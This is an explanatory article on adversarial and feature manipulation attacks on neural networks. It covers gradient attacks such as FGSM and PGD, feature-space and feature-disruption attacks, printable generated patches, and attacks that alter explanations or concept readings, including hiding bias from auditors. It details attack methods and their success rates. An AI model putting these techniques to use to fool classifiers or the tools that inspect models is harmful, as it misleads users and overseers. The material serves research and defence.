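# Feature manipulation attacks on neural networks

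## Neural networks and small harmful changes to their inputs

A feature manipulation attack uses a crafted input, an edit to a neural network's activations, or a change to its weights to alter what the network represents internally. The network then gives a wrong answer or behaves in a way that the usual inspection tools fail to show. The best-studied attacks change only the input, altering a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network names the wrong object. Much of the field's vocabulary and most of its mathematics come from this case.

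### From pixels to a class

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. For an image classifier the first list holds the pixel values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last holds one score for each class. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and passes every result through a simple bent function φ:

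$$h^{(l+1)} = \phi\left(W^{(l)} h^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\right), \qquad h^{(0)} = x$$

The vector $h^{(l)}$ holds the activations of layer $l$. The most common activation function φ in hidden layers is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This nonlinearity matters because, as *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) points out, a stack of purely linear layers can do no more than a single linear layer.

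During training, the layers between input and output develop pattern detectors. For animal photographs, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) lists patterns ranging from edges, through fur textures and ear shapes, to motifs such as "round face". Nobody assigns these patterns in advance. As Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) warn beginners in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, the network finds regularities in the data, and people recognise some of them as features afterwards.

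The last layer is usually linear and computes a score, or logit, for each class $c$ from the final activations $h$. In its simplest form, the logit is $z_c = w_c \cdot h$. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) studies a typical example, a small clothing classifier whose last layer maps 3,136 activations to ten logits, one for each kind of garment. Each $w_c$ is a direction in activation space, and moving $h$ along it raises the logit for class $c$. These directions can overlap, most obviously when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

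The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Add the same amount to every logit and the probabilities stay put, so only the gaps between scores count.

Training a network requires a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on an example. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. *The algebra and the geometry aspect of Deep learning* (2025) notes that this loss is tiny when $p_y$ is near 1. The loss is about 0.01 when $p_y$ is 0.99 and about 4.6 when $p_y$ is 0.01.

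The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each number that could change. Training computes the slopes for the weights, nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Backpropagation finds these slopes by working backwards through the layers with the chain rule, and it can continue to the input, where it yields $\nabla_x L$, one slope for every pixel value. Ordinary training doesn't use the input slopes, but an attacker uses them to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the weights fixed.

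### The discovery

Attacks on simpler classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early known cases to 1988 and notes that in 2004 two groups found inputs that fooled the linear classifiers in spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such inputs for deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Biggio and colleagues independently developed a gradient-based attack the same year.

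Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$, measured by Euclidean length, that makes the network assign $x + r$ to class $l$ while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for label $l$, and adjusted the weighting until the network classified $x + r$ as $l$.

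The attack worked on every image tested, in all the networks studied. AlexNet, then a leading photo classifier, labeled every altered image in one demonstration set an ostrich, although the original images showed various objects. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale of pixel values, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

The amount of noise added to an image does not explain why adversarial changes cause errors. In a test on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, adversarial changes of around 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly.

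The altered images also fooled networks that had not been used to make them. Images made using a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a second network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, 20.3% of the time. Random noise larger than those changes did not fool the second network at all. An attacker can therefore sometimes do damage without seeing the target network.

### What counts as an adversarial example

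The modern definition turns the 2013 question round. It fixes how large a change the attacker may make and asks whether any change of that size succeeds. Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an input with correct label $y$, and

$$B_p(x, \varepsilon) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

the ball of radius ε around $x$ in the norm $\ell_p$. An input $x' = x + \delta$ in this ball is an adversarial example if $f(x') \ne y$. That is the untargeted goal, where any mistake will do. In a targeted attack the adversary picks a wrong class $t$ and needs $f(x') = t$. The added vector δ is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget.

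Papers differ on whether the network must have classified the original input correctly. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) defines an untargeted attack only by a change in the network's answer, $f(x') \ne f(x)$. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that many authors also require the original classification to be correct. Without that requirement, if success means any answer other than the correct label, an image that the network already gets wrong counts as a successful attack with δ = 0.

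The formula also omits the requirement that the correct answer for $x'$ still be $y$. Being in the ball doesn't guarantee this, so researchers choose ε small enough to assume it. The assumption is easy to justify for photographs at the usual values of ε, but less so for other kinds of input.

The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, every pixel value may change, but none by more than ε. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and $\ell_0$ counts how many values change. Public comparisons commonly use a few standard limits. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists leaderboard settings that include $\ell_\infty$ with ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large photo collection in a thousand classes. CIFAR-10 also has an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10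 picture by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit, so a figure for resistance to attack means little unless the reader knows which norm and limit were used.

A budget is one part of a threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Studying attacks is pointless without such limits because, as Carlini and colleagues remark, an unconstrained attacker could flip bits in the weights, plant a backdoor, or change the picture so much that it shows something else. NIST calls attackers white-box if they have full knowledge of the system, and black-box if they have little or none and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attackers are the many cases in between, such as those who know the architecture but not the weights.

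Few real attackers have white-box access. Researchers test against it anyway, partly to find the worst case and partly because of Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in cryptography that security should not rely on keeping a design secret. Attackers with limited access can often succeed too. An attacker who sees the network's scores can estimate the gradient from repeated queries. One who sees only the winning label can search along the boundary between two classes, and according to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The remaining option is to attack a substitute network and hope that the result carries over to the target, as it sometimes did in 2013.

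Small-norm budgets have less to do with real attackers than their prominence suggests. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers looked through 4,600 web pages that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-norm setting is highly limited, but defend it because it is precise and because a network that fails there will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. Withstanding small-norm changes does not, however, show that a network will withstand those attackers.

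### A weighted sum with 3,072 terms

One can work out by hand how such small changes add up. The example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take a score that is only a weighted sum of the inputs, $z = w \cdot x$. A perturbation δ changes it by $w \cdot \delta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the attacker may set each $\delta_i$ anywhere between −ε and ε, and the choice that raises the score most is to push each input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

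$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $n$ = 3,072. Let the weights average 0.01 in size and let ε be 8/255, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the most common case for this dataset. The score then moves by

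$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96$$

although no pixel value moves more than 8 levels in 255. (Values already close to black or white have less room, so on a real picture the total comes out a little lower.)

Raising one logit by 0.96 can change a network's prediction. Suppose a two-class network gives "dog" 71% and "cat" 29%, a gap of 0.9 between the logits. Raising the cat logit by 0.96 while leaving the dog logit alone brings cat to 52%. A more confident network would still predict dog after this change, unless the attacker also lowered the dog logit.

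The total change is large because the sign of each value's change is matched to the sign of its weight. If a coin toss decided each direction instead, most of the contributions would cancel, and with weights all exactly 0.01 in size the typical change would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. The total also grows in proportion to the number of input values, $n$, while the largest change to any one value stays at ε. ImageNet pictures at a common working size have 150,528 values, 49 times as many as in this example. The total does not necessarily grow 49-fold, since weights tend to be smaller where there are more of them, but having more inputs clearly increases it.

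Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier, a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% after the signed perturbation with ε = 0.25. A quarter of the full pixel range is a large change, but most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, and people can still read the altered digits without difficulty.

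### One step, then many

A deep network is no weighted sum, but over a short enough distance its loss behaves roughly like one, with the input gradient in the place of $w$. That gives the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

The attack needs only a single backward pass. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network (a multi-layer design of the time) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Far smaller changes could work on photographs. In one demonstration, changing each value by 0.007 was enough to alter the answer of the network GoogLeNet. That is about the smallest step in an 8-bit image on the scale GoogLeNet used.

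The weakness of the method is that it trusts a slope measured at $x$ over the whole distance ε, and the slope changes on the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attack as a maximisation problem, to find the δ within the budget that makes $L(x + \delta, y)$ as large as possible. They saw the one-step method as a crude first attempt at it. Their preferred attack was projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes many small steps and measures the slope afresh at each one:

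$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\infty(x,\varepsilon)}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside. For $\ell_\infty$, the projection clips each value to within ε of its original value, and the attack then clips it to the valid range from 0 to 1. (The attack increases the loss, so "descent" is accurate only if it refers to the negative loss.) A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the target $t$ and the plus sign with a minus.

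Durgule's settings are representative. The attack starts from a random point in the ball and takes 20 steps of α = 0.25ε. The final measurement uses three random starts and keeps the worst result for each image. The ball is 2ε wide in every coordinate, so eight steps can cross it, and the loss leveled off before the twentieth step.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better. Their evidence covers only gradient attacks on the networks they tried, and they grant that there may be isolated maxima with higher loss that such a search would not find. A successful perturbation may therefore exist even when PGD fails on an image, so Salvatore and colleagues treat any measured robust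 accuracy (the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack) as an upper bound on the true one. Even by that lenient measure, the problem remains unsolved in 2026. The best of four specially hardened ImageNet classifiers examined in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) drops from 79.7% accuracy to 62.3% at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

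## What a feature is, and the ways to manipulate one

PGD targets a model's output by raising the loss, and any changes to the activations are a by-product. Saying that an attacker has manipulated a *feature* is a stronger claim, and it needs some care because researchers use the word for at least three different things.

### Patterns, directions and concepts

In papers on adversarial examples, "feature" mostly means a pattern in the data that helps to predict the label. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) defines such a feature as a function $g_c$ that turns an input into a single number correlated with membership of class $c$ across the dataset. This definition doesn't involve activations. "Cat ears" would qualify, and so would a faint speckle that nobody could see or name, as long as it correlated with the label. Many non-robust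 features are like that speckle.

In interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, a feature is more often a direction in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that the activations of a layer are roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j(x)\, v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, say "is in French", and $a_j(x)$ is the strength of that feature in the input $x$. The directions are the same for every input, and only the strengths vary. A testable consequence of the version that Stevinson and colleagues use is that if two inputs differ mainly in feature $j$, by an amount $k$, their activations should differ by about $k v_j$. Adding $k v_j$ directly to the activations should then have much the same effect as changing the input.

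In the everyday sense, a feature is a concept that a person would name, such as "dog" or "red". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, and deliberately don't require it to have a human name. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) leaves open whether a distinction that a model represents has any adequate translation into human concepts.

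Even interpretability researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things called features: single neurons, directions, the entries of the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns, and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork responsible for some behaviour). *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input that a particular layer encodes, which combines the pattern and the direction. This definition is convenient as long as the pattern, the direction and the concept occur together, but under attack they often don't.

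A pattern in the input, a direction inside the network and a human concept can differ, as a neuron in CLIP shows. CLIP is a vision model that matches pictures with text, and a neuron is the simplest sort of direction, one that runs along a single axis. In 2021 OpenAI found that CLIP's neuron 1330 responds both to pictures of piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers made the neuron fire by adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. Dollar signs are a sensible pattern to learn from captioned pictures, where they presumably appear with money, but they aren't evidence that an animal is a piggy bank. The string and the object activate the same direction, although people have separate concepts for them.

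Conversely, CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and didn't find one. The pattern is in the data and people have a name for the concept, but any matching structure in the activations isn't a single neuron.

Writing on objects remains an effective attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which such text lowered accuracy by 26% on average. The text is also easy to find in a model's activations. *Dyslexify* (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, on open versions of CLIP in a range of sizes. At the last layer, the probes identified the word written across a picture more than 99% of the time. However, a probe can't determine whether the word should have counted as evidence about the object.

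### Limits of the linear picture

The strong version of the hypothesis is that linear directions are the best description of every concept, and the weak version is that they are the best description of some. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, since linear probes work across many models and adding a single direction to the activations can change behaviour in a targeted way. They also cite a good deal of evidence against the strong version, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. Days of the week are a standard counterexample to the strong version. Some language models represent them as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. A single line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, even though they are consecutive days.

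The direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction for changing it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects, which are easy to confuse because a computer stores all of them as lists of numbers. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two features, "fur" along $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and "ears" along $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Adding $v_1$ adds one unit of fur and leaves the ears unchanged. But measuring the fur alone requires a vector $w$ with $w \cdot v_1 = 1$ and $w \cdot v_2 = 0$, which is $w = (1, -0.75)$, about 37 degrees away from $v_1$. The two kinds of vector also transform differently when an invertible matrix $A$ changes the coordinates of the activations, since $v$ becomes $Av$ while $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to keep the reading $w \cdot v$ the same.

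This matters for attacks because most definitions of a feature set one condition on reading it and another on changing it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a human concept. The part must be active when the input contains the concept, and changing the part must change the role that the concept plays in the prediction. Barez and colleagues likewise require a feature to be both predictive of its concept and causally relevant to it. An attacker can target either condition. Interfering with what the network uses tends to produce wrong answers, whereas interfering only with what an observer measures misleads the observer and leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

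### Where an attacker can act

The input is the most exposed point because an attacker needs only the ability to give the network an input, which NIST lists as control of the testing data. To find the most damaging small perturbation, an attacker usually needs the network's weights, repeated queries or a substitute network, but the handwritten labels that fooled CLIP were made with pen and paper. The attacker may also control only part of each input, such as a patch the size of a sticker, or may need a single change that works on many inputs. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) studies changes to inputs partly because they are much easier for a real adversary to make than changes to activations.

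Attackers can also search for an adversarial input using an image generator. A generator turns a short list of numbers into a picture through a series of layers, and the numbers in those layers form its latent code. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) adjusted the latent code of a generator called BigGAN until the patches it produced pushed a photo classifier towards a chosen class. Their main experiments required white-box access to the classifier, because the gradient has to run from the classifier's loss back through the picture and into the generator. The generator can be the attacker's own copy. The classifier still receives an ordinary picture, so using the latent code gives the attacker no extra access to it. The advantage is that the resulting patches can be easier to describe. When Casper and colleagues tried to make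 the classifier mistake bees for flies, optimising pixels directly produced a patch of fine-grained noise, while using the generator produced coloured circles.

To edit the activations directly, an attacker interrupts the computation at some layer and replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The attacker must either run the model or have broken into the machine that runs it. Anyone who has downloaded a model with public weights can make such an edit, as can a company that hosts a model, but a customer who can only send prompts cannot. Unlike an input attack, a direct edit can produce activations that no input would produce.

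The remaining option is to change what the network learns. NIST distinguishes attackers who control some of the training data, with or without its labels, from those who control the model's parameters and those who control the source code. Outsiders may be able to alter the training data, since developers train large models on material from the internet. Attackers tend to gain access to parameters through the supply chain, or through federated learning, in which many participants send updates to a shared model. A backdoor, which stays dormant until a trigger appears, usually requires control of both the training data and the later inputs. Changes to weights are harder to make than changes to inputs, but they last, and they affect everyone who uses the model.

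*SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's survey of attacks on explanations, adds an adversary who controls the whole system, including the tool that explains the model's decisions. This adversary matters mostly when the party being inspected also supplies the explanations.

### What has to stay fixed

One can define the damage by what the attacker leaves unchanged. An adversarial example produces erroneous behaviour, in which the correct answer stays fixed and the network's answer moves away from it. In obfuscated behaviour, the network's answer stays fixed while the attacker changes $E(x)$, whatever an observer uses to look inside the network, such as a heat map of the important pixels or a list of active concepts. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) formulates the attack as shifting $E$ with a small perturbation that leaves the prediction unchanged. *Adversarial attacks and defenses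 in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) sorts the known attacks of this kind into those that alter the data and those that alter the model. When the attacker alters the model, keeping a single prediction fixed is not enough. Noppel and Wressnegger offer two possible conditions: the altered model is about as accurate as the original, or it gives the same answers on nearly all inputs. The second is much stricter, because two classifiers that are each 95% accurate can still disagree on up to 10% of inputs if their mistakes don't overlap.

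A changed explanation can still be true, because the network might have reached the same answer by a different route. Calling the change obfuscation therefore requires evidence that the computation stayed roughly the same. Li and colleagues found such evidence in most of their scenarios, where replacing or adding one token (a word or piece of a word) changed the concepts that a sparse autoencoder detected but barely changed the language model's own activations.

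Answers and explanations can each stay or change, which gives four combinations.

| | Explanation or internal reading stays | Explanation or internal reading changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer stays** | The attack fails. An adversarially trained model sees an altered kidney scan, and its heat map remains on the relevant anatomy (Mouton and colleagues). | Obfuscation. A one-token edit changes the reported concepts while the model's activations hardly move (Li and colleagues). |
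| **Answer changes** | An error behind an unchanged explanation. The network names the wrong class, yet the heat map highlights the same parts of the picture as before. | An open error. An ordinary model misclassifies the altered kidney scan, and its heat map changes markedly (Mouton and colleagues). |

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) cites earlier work that produced cases in the lower left cell, and points out that an explanation that fits the true class can raise a person's confidence in a model that got the answer wrong. In the lower right cell, the explanation may change to support the wrong answer, which the same paper treats as the most direct extension of an adversarial example to explainable models. Obfuscation can do harm even when the answer is right. For example, a bank's model might correctly reject a loan application but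 give a false reason, and the applicant would then fix the wrong thing.

The table also shows why "robust explanation" is an awkward goal. Requiring that explanations never change when the input barely changes rules out obfuscation by small perturbations, but it also means that when a small perturbation flips the model's answer, the explanation will not change. Noppel and Wressnegger found that different authors use the same phrase for different kinds of robustness, and that protection against one adversary's goal may conflict with protection against another's.

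### Hard cases

Stickers that show a real object are the hardest attacks to fit within a perturbation budget. Casper and colleagues pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, and the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". The change is plainly visible and far outside any small-norm ball. They therefore dropped the norm and counted an attack as successful if the network's answer differed from a person's, while limiting how much of the picture the attacker could alter. By that test "fly" is a clear error, since the picture contains only a bee and a traffic light. Adding a bee to a picture of a traffic light also produced "fly", but they did not claim that this case was necessarily adversarial, since the picture now contains an insect and "fly" is a fairly understandable label for it.

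If the sticker shows the target class itself, the network may be right about part of the scene. But that doesn't explain the strength of the generated patches, because when Casper and colleagues used ordinary photographs of the target class as patches, the classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.0024. If the sticker shows a word, the correct answer depends on the task. "Piggy bank" is the right answer if the task is to read the label, but not if it is to name the animal, so the definition only applies once the task is fixed.

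The clause about the correct answer is harder to apply when a perturbation fools people as well as networks. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* compares the model's answer, the human's answer and the truth. In a standard adversarial example the human is right and the model is wrong, so a case where both are wrong falls outside the usual definition. Whether to exclude it depends on where the truth comes from. With a medical scan, the truth is the patient's actual condition, which doesn't change when the image is altered. If doctor and network both miss the disease, both are wrong, and the attacker has done more damage than usual. The paper also considers an especially harmful variant, in which the doctor is already mistaken and the attacker makes the model agree. With an everyday photograph, the correct label depends almost entirely on human judgement.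 If most people see a cat in the altered photograph, then "cat" is correct and a network that gives that answer has made no mistake.

Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by using an artificial task. Each input consisted of groups of numbers, and the true class was the group with the largest sum, so they could recompute the true class after every perturbation and count only the attacks that left it unchanged. Nobody can recompute the true class of a photograph this way, and in their image experiments they assumed that the original label still held.

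Rephrased sentences have the opposite problem to stickers, in that the wording can change a great deal while the correct answer doesn't change at all. Text has no natural counterpart to a small change in brightness. Li and colleagues use the edit distance $d_x$, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace, and assume that it tracks the distance in meaning $d_c$ to within constant factors:

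$$L_1\, d_x \le d_c \le L_2\, d_x, \qquad L_1, L_2 > 0$$

This is a reasonable rough guide for tiny edits, but it can't be true in general. "I enjoyed the film" and "the movie was a pleasure" share almost no words and mean nearly the same, which breaks the left-hand inequality for any useful $L_1$. Inserting "not" into "the film was good" is a single edit that reverses the meaning, so $L_2$ has to be very large. The clause about the fixed answer works better for these examples. A sentiment classifier that calls "I enjoyed the film" positive and its paraphrase negative has made a mistake, however many tokens changed, but it should change its answer when someone inserts "not". We still need a budget stated in terms of meaning, and no one has a precise measure of meaning.

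Finally, a model's owner may add a direction to the activations, for example to make the model's replies more formal. The arithmetic, $h + \alpha v$, is the same as in an attack, but the purpose is different. NIST describes an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform badly against its intended objectives and serve the adversary's instead. Formal replies are what the owner intended, so producing them is not an integrity violation. If the edit also makes the model get facts wrong, that is a product fault rather than an attack, because there is no attacker.

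A model's owner can become an adversary when someone else relies on inspecting the model. Li and colleagues borrow a distinction between cooperative settings, where the party providing an explanation and the party using it have the same goals, and adversarial settings, where their goals conflict. A company that alters its model or explanation tool to hide a bias from an auditor is an adversary, even though it owns the model. Noppel and Wressnegger classify this as an attack called fairwashing. The formula for an edit doesn't determine whether it is an attack, because that depends on whose objectives the edit defeats.

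## Inputs designed to change internal features

In a feature-space attack, the attacker chooses the activations that the input should produce at some internal layer $h^{(k)}$. The objective is defined on that layer and often doesn't include a class. PGD instead targets a wrong output, and the activations take whatever values produce it.

### Copying another picture's activations

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started from two unrelated photographs, a source $x_s$ and a guide $x_g$. In one of their examples the source shows an expensive car and the guide a dog called Max. They looked for a picture that stays within ε of the car in every pixel value, while its activations at layer $k$ come as close as possible to the dog's:

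$$x' = \arg\min_{x} \left\|h^{(k)}(x) - h^{(k)}(x_g)\right\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The budget was usually 10/255. Most tests used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and targeted layers from the second convolutional layer up to FC7, the last layer before the class scores.

The researchers measured closeness by dividing the distance between the activations of the altered picture and the guide by the original distance between those of the source and the guide. At FC7, this ratio averaged 0.12. At that ratio, if the activations of a car and a dog were 100 units apart, those of the altered car would be 12 units from the dog's and at least 88 from the original car's, although people would still see a car. Limiting pixel changes to 5/255 gave a ratio of 0.32, and a limit of 25/255 gave 0.05.

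Activations in early layers were harder to move towards the guide's, presumably because a small change to the input has fewer layers in which to grow. At the second convolutional layer, the ratio was 0.66 with the usual budget and still 0.45 with a budget of 25/255. Layer size doesn't explain the difference, because the optimiser got closer to the guide at the third convolutional layer than at a smaller layer just before it.

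Although the objective includes no class label, CaffeNet gave the altered picture the guide's label in 95 of 100 random pairs of source and guide images, and never gave it the source's label. Other networks gave the guide's label in 97 to 100 of 100 pairs.

Feature attacks also change the label, but they alter the network's internal activations more than attacks aimed only at the label. A label attack can succeed with any activations on the right side of a decision boundary, and it can stop in an unusual part of that region, which can be enormous. Sabour and colleagues compared pictures from their feature attack with ones made by the 2013 method of Szegedy and colleagues, which optimises for a wrong label. They counted the units (single activations) that were non-zero for the original picture, the altered picture or both. At FC7, 39% of these units were active for both pictures after a label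 attack, but only 12% after a feature attack. At the fifth convolutional layer, in the middle of the network, the figures were 70% and 33%.

The replacement activations also look like those of ordinary pictures. In 71 of 100 CaffeNet pairs, the altered picture and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours in activation space. The activations of pictures made by the label attack were not typical of their neighbours in this way.

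The weighted sum with 3,072 terms, in which many tiny aligned changes add up, explains these attacks poorly. Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source picture and optimised against that, but the resulting pictures never got the distance ratio below about 0.8. A linear approximation may be enough to cross a nearby decision boundary, but to bring a picture's activations most of the way to those of an unrelated picture, the attack must account for the network's nonlinearity.

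They also attacked untrained networks. With random weights, the FC7 ratio at 10/255 was 0.26, and with random orthonormal weights it was 0.12, the same as for the trained network. Activations in an untrained network don't mean much, so matching them hardly amounts to imitating the features of a dog. But the result does suggest that activations are easy to move partly because of the architecture rather than the training data.

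The method often failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, where it needed a perturbation budget so large that traces of the guide became visible. It also tended to fail at FC7 of a network retrained to recognise photographic styles, possibly because distances in that layer no longer reflected what the pictures showed.

### Erasing the original content

In *FDA*, Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) introduced the Feature Disruptive Attack, which tries only to destroy the input's existing features, without using a guide as a target. At every layer with a nonlinearity, it weakens the activations that support the current prediction and strengthens all the others.

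No one can say exactly which activations support a prediction, so they used a crude rule. At each position in the image, a layer has one activation per channel. Activations above the average for that position count as support ($S$) and those below it as the rest ($R$). The original picture fixes both sets. For the altered picture $x'$, the attack then tries to raise

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \log \left\|h^{(k)}_{R}(x')\right\|_2 - \log \left\|h^{(k)}_{S}(x')\right\|_2$$

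summed over the layers, while no pixel value moves by more than ε.

Suppose a single position has four channels, with activations of 5, 3, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 2.125, so the first two channels, which are above it, count as support. The loss is log 0.5 − log 5.83, or about −2.5. If the attack changes the activations to 1, 1, 4 and 3, the two weakest channels become the strongest, and the loss rises to log 5 − log 1.41, or about +1.3.

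Ganeshan and colleagues developed the Feature Disruptive Attack because they found that ordinary attacks left much of an image's content in the network's activations. They examined this content with feature inversion, which searches for an image whose activations match a given set. After a PGD attack, the network gave a wrong label, but the recovered image looked remarkably like the one recovered from the clean photograph. After the Feature Disruptive Attack, the original content was gone from the later layers.

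Images reconstructed from the features are suggestive but hard to score, so the evaluation also compared class ranks before and after each attack. ResNet-152, a standard photo classifier, ranks its 1,000 classes by probability. When PGD pushed away from the predicted class, the new top label had been ranked about 21st before the attack, which often means a similar object, such as another breed of dog. When PGD pushed towards the least likely class, the new top label had been ranked about 594th, but the original label only fell to about 90th. With the feature attack, the new top label had been ranked about 413th, and the original label fell to about 380th.

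The feature attack did not always beat PGD on the usual measure, the share of predictions that change. With a budget of 4/255 and five steps, PGD changed 99.5% of ResNet-152's predictions and the feature attack changed 97.7%. On PNASNet, a deeper network, PGD changed 92.6% and the feature attack changed 99.0%. Five steps is a short run for PGD, so more steps might close some of that gap. An attacker who only wants a wrong label has little reason to disrupt features.

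PGD and the feature attack differ in how much they harm another task that reuses the features. The captioning system Show-and-Tell uses an image encoder that began as Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, and was then trained for another two million steps. Ganeshan and colleagues altered images using only the original classifier, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, Show-and-Tell scored 103.2 on clean images, 48.0 after PGD and 4.9 after the feature attack, close to the 2.8 it scored on white noise. PGD had damaged the label far more than the content, much of which the captioner could still use.

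A loss on internal layers can also be used to attack networks that have no classes, where an attack on labels would have nothing to optimise. The researchers used such a loss to disrupt a network that repaints photographs in the style of an artwork.

### Patches from an image generator

The changes so far were too small to see. Casper and colleagues went the other way with their generated patches and made changes that a person can see and describe. The patch has to work on pictures the attacker has not chosen, so the objective averages over many of them:

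$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[L\left(f(A(x, \delta, t, l)),\, y_{t}\right)\right] + L_{\text{reg}}(\delta)$$

Here δ changes the activations inside the generator. $A$ applies a random distortion $t$, such as a blur or a rotation, to the resulting patch and pastes it into a photograph $x$ at a random place $l$. $L$ is the cross-entropy for the target class $y_t$. The last term discourages fine-grained noise.

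The same term can also reward disguise, favoring patches that look realistic and that a classifier confidently assigns to some class other than the target. Training determines which class the patch resembles. The disguise is meant more to show people what kind of realistic object causes the network to make mistakes than to fool them.

Casper and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using patches that could cover a sixteenth of the picture. They compared seven versions of the method, collecting 250 successfully disguised patches for each and testing every patch on 100 photographs. Optimising the pixels directly, with no generator and no disguise terms, gave the weakest attacks. Success varied widely within every version, mainly because some target classes are easier to reach than others.

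To test whether the patches worked in the physical world, the researchers made 100 more, printed the ten best, and photographed each beside nine household objects, such as a banana, a toaster and a pair of sunglasses. The average confidence in the target class was 0.31, more than half of what the same patches achieved digitally. The standard deviation was also 0.31, so even with the ten best patches, some combinations of patch and object worked very well and others not at all.

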